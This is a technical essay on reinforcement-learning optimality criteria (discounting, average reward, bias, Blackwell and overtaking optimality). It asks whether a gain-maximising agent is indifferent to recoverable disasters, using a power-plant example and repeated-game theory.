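Reversals can greatly reduce the reward an agent collects. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, an agent that counts only the next two steps can collect a reward at any time, and the reward grows slightly if it waits. At each step it plans to collect at the next one, so it never collects anything. But small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter bound the loss by how much the weights change over time, so rounding errors in a constant γ are not a serious problem.

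### Horizons that grow with age

An agent can be consistent without a constant γ if it attaches weights to dates instead of delays, giving day t the same weight, or a fixed multiple of it, whenever it decides. The weights can fall more and more slowly, so the agent looks further ahead as it gets older. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes this combination of consistency and a growing horizon as an advantage.

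Hutter recommends quadratic discounting, with weights of about 1/t². In the version 1/(t(t+1)), with days numbered from 1, the weights from day t onward add up to 1/t. Half of that weight lies in the first t of those days, so the agent's horizon equals its age. Hutter finds this natural, since people of age k perhaps do not usually plan more than k years ahead.

The ratio of the loss from the outage to the loss from ruin is now 100/(t+100), so it falls as the date gets later. It is 0.99 on day 1, 0.5 on day 100, 0.09 on day 1,000 and 0.01 on day 10,000. An agent that discounts this way hardly distinguishes the two losses at the start but later treats them very differently.

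*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* uses the weights

$$\gamma_t=\frac{e^{-\sqrt t}}{\sqrt t}$$

Their horizon grows with the square root of the agent's age, which is slow enough to satisfy one of that paper's conditions for low regret. On day 100, half of the remaining weight lies in the next 14 days or so, and the discounted loss from the outage is about 0.98 times the loss from ruin. These figures become about 139 days and 0.39 on day 10,000, and about 1,387 days and 0.05 on day 1,000,000.

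An agent with a growing horizon will still accept ruin in exchange for 1 unit now if the ruin is far enough away, but the required delay grows over time. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), an agent on day k accepts if the ruin is more than k² days away, which is 10,000 days on day 100 and a million on day 1,000. Any weights with a finite total allow the trade at some delay, because the weight remaining after a date approaches zero as the date gets later, so sufficiently distant ruin weighs less than 1 unit now.

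The agent refuses at every delay only if its weights have an infinite total, which can happen when the risk of closure is uncertain. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes that a discount function can represent a distribution of end times. If the plant's daily risk is constant but unknown, and follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.01, the chance of surviving t days is the hyperbolic function 1/(1+0.01t). The plant then has a one-in-six chance of reaching day 500, compared with less than 1% if the risk is known to be 0.01, because its risk may be below the mean. An operator who treats each day of survival as evidence of a lower risk stays consistent, because the updated weights are a constant multiple of the original ones.

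Under these weights, the 100-day outage on day 500 is a loss of about 15, but ruin on any date is an infinite loss, and no finite payment can offset it. The value of an undamaged plant is also infinite, so the operator can no longer rank policies by their total value. Lattimore and Hutter allow such weights only in environments where the expected rewards shrink fast enough for the remaining value to go to zero.

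Hutter compares general discounting with the average reward by following an agent as it ages. He asks whether the normalised discounted value of the rewards from day k onward approaches the long-run average as k grows. If the rewards are bounded, and the discount weights never increase and have a finite total, the two limits are equal whenever both exist. He wanted a result that did not depend on recoverability, and notes that the real world contains irreversible losses, such as losing an arm.

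The average reward and the discounted value can each fail to converge as the agent ages. If the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age or faster, the discounted value converges whenever the average does. If the horizon grows in proportion to age or more slowly, the average converges whenever the discounted value does. A constant γ has a fixed horizon, so only the second guarantee applies. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for three, 0 for four and so on. The average settles at one half, but with a constant γ the value eventually swings between almost 0 and almost 1, because the runs become much longer than the horizon. With quadratic discounting, the value settles at one half.

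Constant and quadratic discounting differ in the same way on the outages on days 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, which leave the gain at 1. With a constant γ of 0.99, the normalised value falls to about 0.37 at the start of every outage, however late it comes. With quadratic discounting, these drops shrink towards zero and the value tends to 1. As the quadratic discounter's horizon grows, it becomes indifferent to rare recoverable losses, like the gain-maximising agent.

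After a single outage, the value of the rewards from day k onward tends to 1 as k grows under either kind of discounting, because the lost days eventually fall before day k and are no longer counted.

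## Finer criteria that do count a finite loss

A 100-day outage does not change the gain, and under a fixed discount factor an outage today can count for more than the loss of the whole plant years from now. We can avoid both faults by comparing policies' discounted values as γ rises towards 1. Each value then separates into a part that reflects the gain, a much smaller part that reflects finite losses, and a still smaller part that reflects when those losses occur.

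### The discounted value near γ = 1

For a stationary policy π in a finite MDP, the discounted value is

$$V_\gamma(\pi,s)=\frac{g(\pi,s)}{1-\gamma}+h(\pi,s)+e_\gamma(\pi,s)$$

where h is the bias and the last term tends to 0 as γ approaches 1. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this form to Blackwell's 1962 paper. The last term is itself a series in powers of (1−γ)/γ, and Veinott used the full series in 1969 to find policies that are optimal under a whole family of criteria.

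With extra states to count the days, the policy with a single mistake on day t is stationary, so the expansion applies to it. The maintained plant is worth 1/(1−γ), and an outage starting on day t subtracts the weights of 100 days. For γ close to 1, the weight γ^k is about 1−k(1−γ), and the dates from t to t+99 add up to 100t+4,950. The cost of the outage is therefore

$$\sum_{k=t}^{t+99}\gamma^k=100-(1-\gamma)(100t+4{,}950)+\text{smaller terms}$$

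The outage does not change the gain term, and it lowers the bias by 100 whatever its date. The date appears only in the term that vanishes. With γ = 0.9999 and an outage on day 0, the first two terms of the cost give 99.505, compared with an exact figure of 99.507. For an outage on day 1,000, they give 89.5, compared with 90.0. The approximation is less accurate for the later outage because it is only good when the effective horizon is much longer than the wait for the loss.

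Ruin on day t leaves the operator with t days of income, worth t − (1−γ)t(t−1)/2 plus smaller terms. The gain term falls from 1/(1−γ) to 0, or by p/(1−γ) if ruin has only probability p. Each day of delay brings in one more day's income, so the date of ruin appears in the bias, while the date of an outage first appears in the next term.

Cao and Zhang (2005), in *The nth-Order Bias Optimality for Multi-chain Markov Decision Processes*, derive the coefficients of such a series without using discounting at all. Their second-order bias is

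$$-\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(k+1)\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_k-g\right]$$

The ordinary bias gives a shortfall the same weight on every date, while the second-order bias gives it a weight that grows with the date. Because of the minus sign, a later shortfall gives a higher score. For the outage, the second-order bias is 100t+5,050, which is 100 more than the figure in the cost formula because the full series uses powers of (1−γ)/γ instead of 1−γ.

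### Bias and overtaking optimality

A policy is bias-optimal if it is gain-optimal and no other gain-optimal policy has a larger bias from any state. The bias is

$$h(\pi,s)=\lim_{N\to\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(r_k-g)\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

If the rewards settle into a repeating cycle, this running sum may oscillate forever, so we take the long-run average of the running sums instead. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) uses an equivalent definition: a policy is bias-optimal if the gap between its discounted value and the best possible one goes to 0 as γ approaches 1. For the operator who causes one outage, that gap goes to 100, so the operator's policy is not bias-optimal. The outages on days 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on leave the gain at 1 but make the running sum fall without limit.

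The bias does separate the policies in the example from *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* where every gain is −1. The example is a two-state MDP from Martin Puterman's textbook. The second state gives −1 per step forever. In the first state, the agent can take a reward of 10 and move to the second state, or take a reward of 5 and move with probability one half. If it always takes the 5, it stays for two steps on average, so its expected reward before moving is also 10, but it starts losing 1 per step one step later on average. This policy has a bias of 12, compared with 11 for taking the 10. An agent that maximises the discounted value prefers the 5 only if γ is above 10/11, or about 0.909. With a smaller γ, it gives too much weight to the immediate reward and takes the 10.

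Overtaking optimality compares running totals directly. A policy with expected rewards $r_k$ is overtaking optimal if, against every other policy with expected rewards $r'_k$,

$$\liminf_{N\to\infty}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}(r_k-r'_k)\ge 0$$

In other words, any amount by which its total trails another policy's must eventually shrink to zero. Sometimes no policy meets this intuitive requirement. One example is the earlier agent whose first action gives either 2 or c and whose later rewards alternate between 0 and 2. It receives 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on if it takes the 2, and c, 2, 0, 2 and so on if it takes c. The first total minus the second alternates between 2−c and −c. When c is between 0 and 2, each choice's total repeatedly falls behind the other's by an amount that doesn't shrink, so neither choice is overtaking optimal.

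Average overtaking optimality avoids this problem by averaging the differences between the running totals. In the example, the average is 1−c, so the agent should take the 2 if c is below 1 and take c if c is above 1. In a finite MDP, a policy is average-overtaking optimal exactly when it is bias-optimal.

### Veinott's family and Blackwell optimality

Veinott's criteria look further and further down the expansion. For n = −1, 0, 1 and so on, a policy π* is n-discount optimal if, for every policy π and every state s,

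$$\lim_{\gamma\to1}\frac{V_\gamma(\pi^*,s)-V_\gamma(\pi,s)}{(1-\gamma)^{n}}\ge 0$$

With n = −1, the formula multiplies the difference by 1−γ, which leaves only the gain. With n = 0, it also compares the biases. With n = 1, it divides by 1−γ, which makes the next term count too. If one policy has its outage on day 0 and another on day 10,000, their discounted values differ by about 1,000,000(1−γ). This difference goes to 0, so the policies tie at n = 0. At n = 1, the limit is 1,000,000 in favour of the policy with the later outage.

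Each criterion in the family requires optimality under the ones before it, and a later criterion can distinguish between policies that are both bias optimal. Dewanto and Gallagher give a three-state example in which two policies each collect a total reward of 2 before reaching a state that gives 0 forever. Both policies have a gain of 0 and a bias of 2, so only the criterion with n = 1 selects the one that collects its reward sooner.

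A policy is Blackwell optimal if it maximises the discounted value at every γ from some number below 1, the critical discount factor, up to 1. Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has such a policy. Smallwood later showed why the optimal policy stops changing as γ approaches 1. The range of discount factors splits into finitely many intervals, and one policy is optimal throughout each. The policy for the last interval is Blackwell optimal. It is also n-discount optimal for every n, and Veinott showed that checking n up to the number of states is enough to find it. In a recurrent MDP, where a stationary policy repeats any mistake it makes, a gain-optimal stationary policy is already Blackwell optimal, so the finer criteria don't narrow the choice further.

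The table ranks four outcomes for the plant from best (1) to worst (4), with an equals sign for ties. The last row shows a fixed discount factor for comparison.

| Criterion | No outage | Outage on day 0 | Outage on day 10,000 | Ruin on day 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward (n = −1) | 1= | 1= | 1= | 4 |
| Bias (n = 0) and average overtaking | 1 | 2= | 2= | 4 |
| Overtaking | 1 | 2= | 2= | 4 |
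| n-discount with n ≥ 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Blackwell | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

All the undiscounted criteria rank ruin last because any increase in gain still outweighs any finite loss. A discounting operator ranks ruin on day 10,000 as worse than an outage on day 0 only if γ is above about 0.99966.

### Which criteria the axioms allow

Bias optimality has a justification beyond repairing the average, because it follows from a few conditions on rational preference. Suppose an agent compares streams of expected rewards. Raising the reward in even one period must make a stream better. Swapping the rewards on two dates must leave it equally good. If one stream beats another whenever we replace all rewards after a sufficiently late date with zeros in both, it must be at least as good when we replace nothing. Putting the same reward in front of both streams,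 or adding the same third stream to both, must not change their ranking.

A stationary policy that is best among stationary policies under any preference of this kind must be bias-optimal. An agent that satisfies the conditions therefore cannot be indifferent to a needless 100-day outage. It also cannot care about the date of the outage, since swapping 100 pairs of days moves the outage from day 0 to day 10,000. Blackwell optimality and the criteria with n ≥ 1 violate the swapping condition because they rank a later outage above an earlier one, which is a slight preference for early rewards however patient the agent is.

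The conditions so far allow preferences that cannot rank some streams, such as the preference behind overtaking optimality. A different set of three conditions determines the whole ranking of the streams that stationary policies generate, and only the average-overtaking ranking satisfies all three. Two of them are the earlier requirement that every improvement counts and the earlier rule about adding the same stream to both sides. The third is a compensation principle: delaying a stream by one period and filling the gap with its long-run average leaves it exactly as good as before.

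The compensation principle explains why the agent choosing between 2 and c is indifferent at c = 1. Taking c delays the stream 2, 0, 2, 0 by one step, and the average of that stream is 1. The same principle puts the loss from the outage at 100, because an outage on day 0 delays the plant's normal income by 100 days and the plant earns 0 on each of those days instead of the 1 that would compensate for the delay. Of these three conditions, the average-reward criterion fails only the requirement that every improvement counts.

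### Algorithms for bias and Blackwell optimality

Finding a bias-optimal policy is harder than finding a gain-optimal one because the equations are nested. When the best gain is the same from every state, it satisfies

$$g^*+h(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\Big\}$$

where r(s,a) is the expected reward for action a in state s and p(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′. This equation determines g*, but Yu and Heidt note that it has infinitely many solutions for h. A policy that picks a maximising action everywhere is gain-optimal and may still have a poor bias. To find the largest bias, we need a second equation that contains the second-order bias and chooses among the actions that tie in the first.

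In 1996, Mahadevan pointed out that, for this reason, none of the existing average-reward learning algorithms could guarantee bias optimality. He proposed one that learns a model of the environment and uses it to solve the nested equations. In a test where the agent decides whether to admit new arrivals to a queue, it used the queue much more efficiently than a gain-optimal method. He also proposed a version of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience without a model, but he had no convergence guarantee for it because the usual approximation method might not converge when applied to nested equations.

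If the transition probabilities and rewards are known, policy iteration works at every order. It starts with some policy and repeatedly switches to better actions until no switch helps. Cao and Zhang show that an improvement in the bias of one order depends on the bias of the next, just as an improvement in the gain depends on the ordinary bias. They use this to search for a bias-optimal policy in one phase instead of the two in Puterman's book, which may save computation.

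A later policy gradient method by Dewanto and Gallagher first adjusts a policy's parameters to raise its gain. Once the gain seems to have stopped rising, the method raises the bias instead, with a penalty that keeps the policy from leaving the gain-optimal region.

In *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning Near-Blackwell-Optimal Policies for Real-World Applications*, Schneckenreither (2020) estimates the average reward separately and subtracts it before discounting. In his example, an agent chooses between a loop with rewards 2 then 0 and a loop with rewards 0 then 2. Both have an average reward of 1, and their biases from the starting state are 0.5 and −0.5. But an agent that has settled on the first loop loses no bias by going round the second loop once, because it has collected the same total by the time it returns. His algorithm therefore uses two discount factors.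 With a factor of 0.999, the two choices score almost the same, 0.493 and 0.492. With 0.8, they score 0.555 and 0.145, so the agent takes the earlier reward. The algorithm found the optimal policy in all three test problems, including a queue with admission control.

Most of this work assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Yu and Heidt extend it to MDPs with traps, using an algorithm that requires the set of possible transitions but not their probabilities. It divides the states into groups within which the agent can move freely, learns the best gain in each group, and then learns whether to stay in a group or leave it. This is enough for gain optimality, but the resulting policy may perform badly before it settles into its long-run behaviour. Another algorithm estimates the optimal bias from discounted values and uses it to search for nearly bias-optimal policies. Yu and Heidt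 prove that this algorithm converges with probability 1, and in their experiments it consistently improved early performance.

Blackwell optimality also has a use in training language models that reason at length before answering. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to select the shortest responses among those that maximise accuracy. If a correct answer earns 1 and the model then stops, the total reward depends only on accuracy. The length of the response, like the date of an outage, affects only timing, so it changes only the part of the discounted value that vanishes as γ approaches 1.

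Wang and Si measure early losses over any finite period rather than in the limit. In their robust setting, the agent does not know which of several models is true and maximizes the average reward it can guarantee in the worst case. The "transient value" of a policy is its expected total reward over the first n steps minus n times that guaranteed average. Ordinary learning algorithms keep exploring forever, so their transient value can fall without bound, typically like −√n. Wang and Si construct a policy that follows the best stationary policy for the worst-case model and switches to a learning algorithm only when a statistical test rejects that model. This policy achieves the best guaranteed average, and its transient loss never exceeds a fixed amount of the same order as the span, the difference between the largest and smallest bias.

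### The critical discount factor

Ordinary discounted methods can find a Blackwell-optimal policy if γ is above the critical value. But that value depends on the environment, which a learning agent does not know, and it can be arbitrarily close to 1.

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, shows this with a corridor. The agent can stay at one end and receive a tiny reward ε at every step, or walk H steps to the other end and receive 1 at every step from then on. Staying has the higher discounted value whenever ε is greater than γ^H, so the critical discount factor is the Hth root of ε. With ε = 0.01, it is about 0.955 for a corridor of 100 steps, 0.9954 for 1,000 steps and 0.99954 for 10,000 steps. Denis remarks that researchers most often choose values around 0.9. At 0.9, the agent would walk at most 43 steps to raise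 its reward per step from 0.01 to 1.

Small probabilities have a similar effect. In the plant example, a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin today carries an expected discounted loss of 10⁻⁹/(1−γ). This exceeds the loss from a 100-day outage that is certain to happen only if the effective horizon is longer than about 100 billion days, or 274 million years, so no discount factor in practical use gives the same ranking as the gain.

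Denis proves that even with γ above the critical value, a policy whose value is within any given error of the best may not be gain-optimal. In the 1,000-step corridor with γ = 0.9955, just above the critical value, the values of walking and staying differ by only about 0.22. An algorithm that guarantees a value within 0.25 of the best could therefore return staying, which earns one hundredth of the achievable average.

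A γ extremely close to 1 causes a different problem, which Dewanto and Gallagher attribute to the finite precision of computers. The gain term becomes so large that rounding removes the other terms. At γ = 0.9999999, for example, the working plant is worth 10 million. In single precision, a common number format with about seven significant digits, values of that size are 1 apart. The loss of 100 from an outage is still visible, but moving the outage from day 0 to day 1,000 changes the value by only 0.01, which is too small to register. A usable γ must therefore lie between the critical value and a practical upper limit that depends on the implementation.

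### Near-ties in the gain

These criteria are also hard to apply when the gain must be learned from data, because a small error in the gain outweighs any difference in bias. Suppose the operator can close the plant for 100 days to fit new equipment, after which it earns 1+θ a day. If θ is 0, the closure is a pure loss and a bias-optimal operator avoids it. If θ is even slightly positive, the upgrade raises the gain and all the undiscounted criteria recommend it. When daily income has a standard deviation of about 1, an average over a million days has a standard error of 0.001. If θ is 0, an operator who simply trusts the estimated gains will therefore decide by chance whether to upgrade.

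The critical discount factor jumps at the same point. For positive θ, the upgrade has the higher discounted value if γ^100(1+θ) is greater than 1. This requires γ above about 0.99999 when θ is 0.001 and above about 0.99999999 when θ is a millionth. When θ is exactly 0, refusing the upgrade is optimal at every γ, so the critical value drops to 0. A tiny error in estimating the environment can therefore give a critical value near 1 when the true value is 0, or the reverse.

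Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, study a similar example in which two policies have long-run averages of 2 and 2+θ and the first has the better immediate rewards. They show that an agent can learn bias optimality by treating near-ties as ties, even though no statistical test can establish that θ is exactly 0. Their algorithm, HOPE, keeps every action within a tolerance of the best, then compares the remaining actions by the bias of the next order. The tolerance after t steps is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. Estimation errors shrink faster than this, so when θ is 0 the policies stay tied and the algorithm chooses between them by bias. It eventually detects any nonzero θ.

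HOPE's probability of recommending a wrong policy goes to 0 for any order of optimality, up to and including Blackwell optimality. This guarantee covers only the recommendation. While learning, HOPE chooses its actions uniformly at random, which would mean skipping maintenance on half the days when the plant is working. Boone and Tuynman also assume that the MDP is communicating, so the agent cannot ruin itself by exploring.

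An agent may have the right policy without being able to tell. Boone and Tuynman prove that a learning algorithm can stop after a finite time and certify its answer at any required confidence level below 100% only if the MDP has exactly one Bellman-optimal policy. In a communicating MDP, a policy is Bellman-optimal if its own gain and bias satisfy the equation for g* above. The same condition applies whether the agent wants a gain-optimal, bias-optimal or Blackwell-optimal policy.

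The operator who chooses between a repair of 100 days and one of 10,000 days can obtain a certificate. Both repairs are compatible with gain optimality, but the bias of the slow policy does not satisfy the equation, because switching to the fast repair would improve that bias. With the θ = 0 upgrade, the operator cannot certify from any finite amount of data that the 100-day closure is a waste, even if the operator can also convert the plant back. This is because upgrading and leaving the plant alone are both Bellman-optimal. Under the policy of upgrading, the old plant has a bias of −100. Waiting another day earns the average of 1 and leaves those 100 days still to be lost, so waiting and upgrading at once tie in the equation.

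## What an optimal agent's indifference to recoverable disasters amounts to

An operator who maximises the gain does equally well with or without the 100-day outage. The mathematics supports only part of the further conclusion that such an agent doesn't care about disasters it can recover from and would even cause them.

### The argument and its premises

Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The agent maximises its gain and nothing else.
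2. The disaster ends.
3. After the disaster, the agent can earn the same long-run average as before.
4. Therefore the agent has no reason to avoid the disaster.

A finite loss doesn't change the long-run average reward, so the conclusion follows if "no reason" means no difference in that average, but the premises are less certain than this inference.

One objection to the premise about the agent's aim is that the algorithm an agent runs may be stricter than the criterion. Many average-reward algorithms solve the equation for g* and h, then pick the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and expected bias of the next state. For the plant, the bias is 0 when the plant works and −j when j days of outage remain. Maintenance scores 1 + 0 = 1, while skipping it scores 0 − 99 = −99. The gap of 100 is the total reward lost to the outage, so this agent maintains the plant even though maximizing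 the gain alone doesn't require it.

But the algorithm doesn't break every tie this well. Closing the plant for the 100-day upgrade that adds nothing to its income can still tie with running it, so the agent may waste those 100 days.

A different objection is that no real disaster is certain to end. If the outage has a probability p of lasting forever, it lowers the gain by p, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. But avoiding it may also risk permanent loss. If fitting a new boiler in one day instead of a million raised the chance of permanent loss by one in a billion, the operator would still choose the slower method. Uncertainty about recovery makes the agent careful about permanent loss, but the agent still ignores how long a finite outage lasts.

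The remaining premise is only that the agent can return to its old average. It doesn't establish when the agent will do so or whether its reward measures everything the disaster destroyed, and both gaps are serious.

### Indifference, willingness and preference

Someone who says an agent doesn't mind a recoverable disaster may mean that the agent is indifferent to it, would accept it in exchange for something else, or prefers it.

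Indifference means that two policies tie and the criterion leaves the choice open. Lewis and Puterman call the gain "underselective" for this reason. The order in which a program lists the actions, a random number or a second objective could break the tie. In an example from the lecture notes *Repeated Games*, a loss of 1 followed by a gain of 2, with nothing afterwards, ties with receiving nothing under the long-run average. Under overtaking, which compares running totals, the agent takes the loss and the gain. Under discounting it does so only if γ is above one half. The example also shows that the indifference covers finite gains as well as losses. A single payment of a million would not give a gain-maximising operator a reason to cause an outage, because the payment adds nothing to the average either.

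A preference for disaster would mean ranking a stream of rewards with a needless outage above the same stream without it. The gain never ranks streams this way. *Repeated Games* requires that replacing one period's outcome with a better one never makes a stream worse, and the long-run average meets this condition. If a gain-maximising agent causes an outage, an observer can conclude that the outage left its gain unchanged or brought some lasting benefit, but not that the agent wanted the outage for its own sake.

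Willingness to incur a loss is a stronger property than indifference to it. Suppose the operator can rebuild the plant, which would close it for 100 days but raise its earnings from 1 to 1.01 a day afterward. The operator loses 100 during the closure and recovers 0.01 a day, breaking even 10,000 days after the plant reopens, or about 27 years. An operator maximizing the gain rebuilds because 1.01 is greater than 1, regardless of how long the closure lasts. If the rebuild took 100 years, the operator would still go ahead, even though breaking even would take another 10,000 years.

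A discounting operator goes ahead only if γ^100 × 1.01 is greater than 1, which requires γ above about 0.9999. At γ = 0.999, closing the plant to rebuild it is worth 914 on the day of closure, against 1,000 for leaving it alone. To justify the closure, the new income would have to be at least 1.11 a day at γ = 0.999 and 2.74 a day at γ = 0.99. For the 100-year rebuild, with an income of 1.01 a day afterwards, γ would have to exceed about 0.9999997.

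This can fairly be described as a willingness to accept disasters, even though every factory closes now and then for a refit. An ordinary investor limits how long an investment may take to pay for itself. Under the gain criterion there is no such limit, and a planned closure counts the same as an explosion that happens to clear the site for a better plant.

This willingness is closely tied to a property people usually want in an agent. Modica (2025), in *Notes for Repeated Games*, considers a player who can gain an amount G in one period and then lose ε in every later period. The player should refuse if the discount factor is at least G/(G+ε), so a patient enough player refuses any one-period gain, however large, that leads to a permanent loss, however small. The same threshold applies to accepting a loss of G in one period for a permanent gain of ε. With G at a million and ε at 0.01, the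 threshold is 0.99999999. Above it, the player turns down a million today to avoid losing 0.01 a day forever, and also accepts a loss of a million today to gain 0.01 a day forever. Except at the threshold itself, where the player is indifferent, any discount factor that produces the first choice also produces the second.

Bias and Blackwell optimality remove the indifference, since both rule out a needless outage, but they leave the willingness in place. For γ close to 1, the discounted value of rebuilding at once minus that of never rebuilding is approximately

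$$\frac{0.01}{1-\gamma}-101$$

The fraction comes from the difference in gain. The 101 comes from the bias, because the closure costs 100 days of income at the new rate of 1.01. As γ approaches 1, the fraction grows without bound, so a Blackwell-optimal operator rebuilds. A bias-optimal operator also rebuilds, because never rebuilding is not gain-optimal.

The finer criteria do affect how the operator rebuilds. The operator chooses a 100-day closure over a 200-day one that gives the same result, and starts at once because each day of waiting loses 0.01. *Repeated Games* notes that if one stream is strictly better than another by long-run average, it is also strictly better under discounting for some discount factor close enough to 1. So an agent can't avoid being willing to accept the closure just by becoming more patient.

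### A repair that can always wait

Suppose the plant has already stopped, and the operator can restart it on any day with immediate effect. A plan to restart it on day n has a gain of 1, whatever n is, so on any given day, waiting one more day doesn't lower the gain. But an operator who keeps waiting never restarts the plant, and the gain is 0, the same as after ruin.

The best achievable gain is still 1 on every day of the outage, so no single day of waiting lowers it, and we can't identify one day as the operator's mistake. The loss comes only from delaying forever. In Hutter's example of an agent that keeps putting off its only reward, never acting was still gain-optimal, but here a restart would bring income forever, so an operator that never restarts loses all of that income.

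A defender of the gain can reply that the operator who never restarts is not optimal, so the case is irrelevant to optimal agents. This is correct for an operator who chooses a policy once and sticks to it. But an operator who replans each morning can adopt an optimal plan every time and still never restart, since "restart tomorrow" is optimal every morning. Unlike under hyperbolic discounting, the operator's preferences never reverse, because restarting today and restarting tomorrow tie on every day of the outage.

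Requiring a stationary policy only partly prevents long delays in restarting the plant. A stationary policy that doesn't randomise either restarts the plant whenever it is idle or never restarts it, and only the first is gain-optimal. But a randomised policy that restarts it with a chance of one in a million each day also has a gain of 1, and the average wait is about 2,700 years.

Under the bias, each day of waiting loses 1 unit of reward, so the operator restarts at once. The same is true under discounting when the restart is immediate. The running plant has value 1/(1−γ), and a day's delay multiplies this by γ, which reduces it by exactly 1 for any discount factor.

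However, if recovery takes time, discounting can make a recoverable outage permanent, just as it can keep the agent at the poor end of Denis's corridor. Suppose the repair takes 100 days without income, and the idle plant brings in 0.4 a day in rent until repairs begin. At γ = 0.99, collecting the rent forever is worth 40 and repairing now is worth 36.6, so the operator never repairs the plant. At γ = 0.999, the figures are 400 and 905, so the operator repairs it immediately.

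### What has to recover

When recoverability is defined by gain, it depends only on the long-run rate of reward. If an explosion kills ten workers, and the plant reopens after 100 days with new staff and earns 1 a day as before, the loss counts as recoverable even though the workers are still dead.

One can reasonably blame the reward rather than the criterion, since an agent whose reward leaves out deaths will disregard them under any criterion. If deaths matter, the reward should include them. Under the gain, however, the penalty has to continue forever. A penalty of a billion on the day of the explosion is a finite loss, so it leaves the gain unchanged. If the designer instead lowers every reward after the explosion by 0.01, the best achievable gain falls from 1 to 0.99. The explosion is then a trap by definition, and the agent has a reason to avoid it.

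Under discounting, a loss can be represented as either a single penalty or a permanent daily one. A penalty of 0.01 a day forever is equivalent to a single penalty of 0.01/(1−γ) on the first day, which is 1 at γ = 0.99 and 100 at γ = 0.9999.

Even with a permanent penalty, the agent will trade the workers' lives for a large enough lasting improvement. The designer decides how large by setting the penalty. If the penalty is 0.01 a day, the agent will accept the explosion in exchange for any improvement that adds more than 0.01 a day forever. For example, it will accept an explosion that makes possible a plant earning 1.02 a day, because the gain after the penalty is 1.01.

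Repeated disasters are a further problem because the state must record each explosion. A second explosion needs another state with a larger penalty, and a finite MDP has only finitely many states. If the record stops at ten explosions, the agent loses only the income from the outage after an eleventh, and that loss does not affect the gain.

The hardest question for the designer is whether to treat a harm as permanent. If a poisoned river takes 500 years to recover, an accurate penalty stops after 500 years and has no effect on the gain. If a faint trace of the poison remains forever, an accurate penalty never stops, and it outweighs any finite number of 500-year poisonings. Under the gain, a harm with a fixed date and a certain outcome therefore counts either for nothing or for more than every finite loss. Someone who thinks a death is a permanent loss can defend a permanent penalty as accurate.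 Someone who thinks it is an enormous but finite loss, perhaps the decades the worker would have lived, can express this accurately in the bias or the discounted value but not in the gain.

### Agents with a last day

One might object that none of this applies to real agents, because no agent lives forever. Over a life of T steps, a loss of L lowers the average reward by L/T, which is never zero.

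This objection removes the indifference entirely, because dividing by a fixed T doesn't change the order of the totals. An agent that maximises its average over a known finite life therefore avoids every needless loss, even if it lives for a billion days. Over a long life, though, a policy with one outage is still nearly optimal. Over 10,000 days, the 100-day outage lowers the average by 0.01, so an agent that settles for an average within 0.01 of the best may still cause one. Sorin (1992), in *Repeated Games with Complete Information*, uses the same kind of approximation to connect endless games with long finite ones. He calls a set of strategies a uniform equilibrium if, for any small amount chosen, no player can raise their average by more than that amount by departing from it, provided the game is long enough.

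An operator with a finite horizon may still be willing to rebuild, but only if the plant will run for long enough. Over T days, rebuilding earns 1.01 × (T − 100) and leaving the plant alone earns T, so rebuilding pays if T is more than 10,100 days, or about 28 years. An operator with a 20-year lease should refuse, and one with a 40-year lease should accept. A 100-year closure would need a life of more than 10,000 years. A finite life therefore limits the payback time, which the gain does not.

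A known last day also affects which losses are recoverable. If the plant closes for good on a fixed date, an outage that lasts for the final 100 days loses exactly as much reward as ruin at the start of those 100 days.

Theorists who use infinite-horizon models know the models are unrealistic. Rubinstein (1979) says this explicitly in *Equilibrium in Supergames with the Overtaking Criterion* and defends the infinite horizon as an approximation. In a game with a known last round, a player cannot threaten to retaliate after that round. This undermines the threats in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Sorin adds that players usually don't know how long the real game will last.

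An unknown closing date is also a reasonable assumption for the plant, but it doesn't justify using the gain as the criterion. If the plant has a constant chance of closing each day, the expected total reward is a discounted sum, in which every outage counts. An uncertain closing date gives the operator a reason to look far ahead, but not to ignore a finite loss along the way.

### Punishment in repeated games

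Game theorists in the 1970s used the same property of long-run averages to prove theorems about cooperation. In a repeated game, players play the same game round after round and see all past moves. If one of them breaks an agreed pattern of play, the others can punish this by holding that player's payoff to the lowest level they can force. Punishing often hurts the punishers too, so the threat works only if they would carry it out. The formal version of this requirement, which Sorin (2023) traces to Selten's work of 1975, is that after any history of play the punishment must be an equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by departing from it alone.

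Under long-run averages, this requirement is easy to meet. Aumann and Shapley, in *Long-term competition* (1994, circulated in manuscript since 1976), and Rubinstein independently proved that the players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each player at least the payoff the others can hold that player to. The players punish a deviator just long enough to cancel the gain from deviating, then return to the agreed pattern. As Sorin explains, the punishment can be finite and so has no effect on the payoff. The punisher returns to the old average, just as the operator does after an outage.

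Similarly, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) point out in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* that a player in a repeated game who cares about the long-run average payoff strictly prefers to deviate only if deviating brings gains in infinitely many rounds.

Indifference is enough for these theorems because an equilibrium requires only that no player can do better by departing from it. Punishers get the same payoff whether or not they punish, and the theorist specifies that they do. The theorems don't require anyone to want to punish, so the parallel supports the claim that an optimal agent is indifferent to a finite loss, but not that it prefers one.

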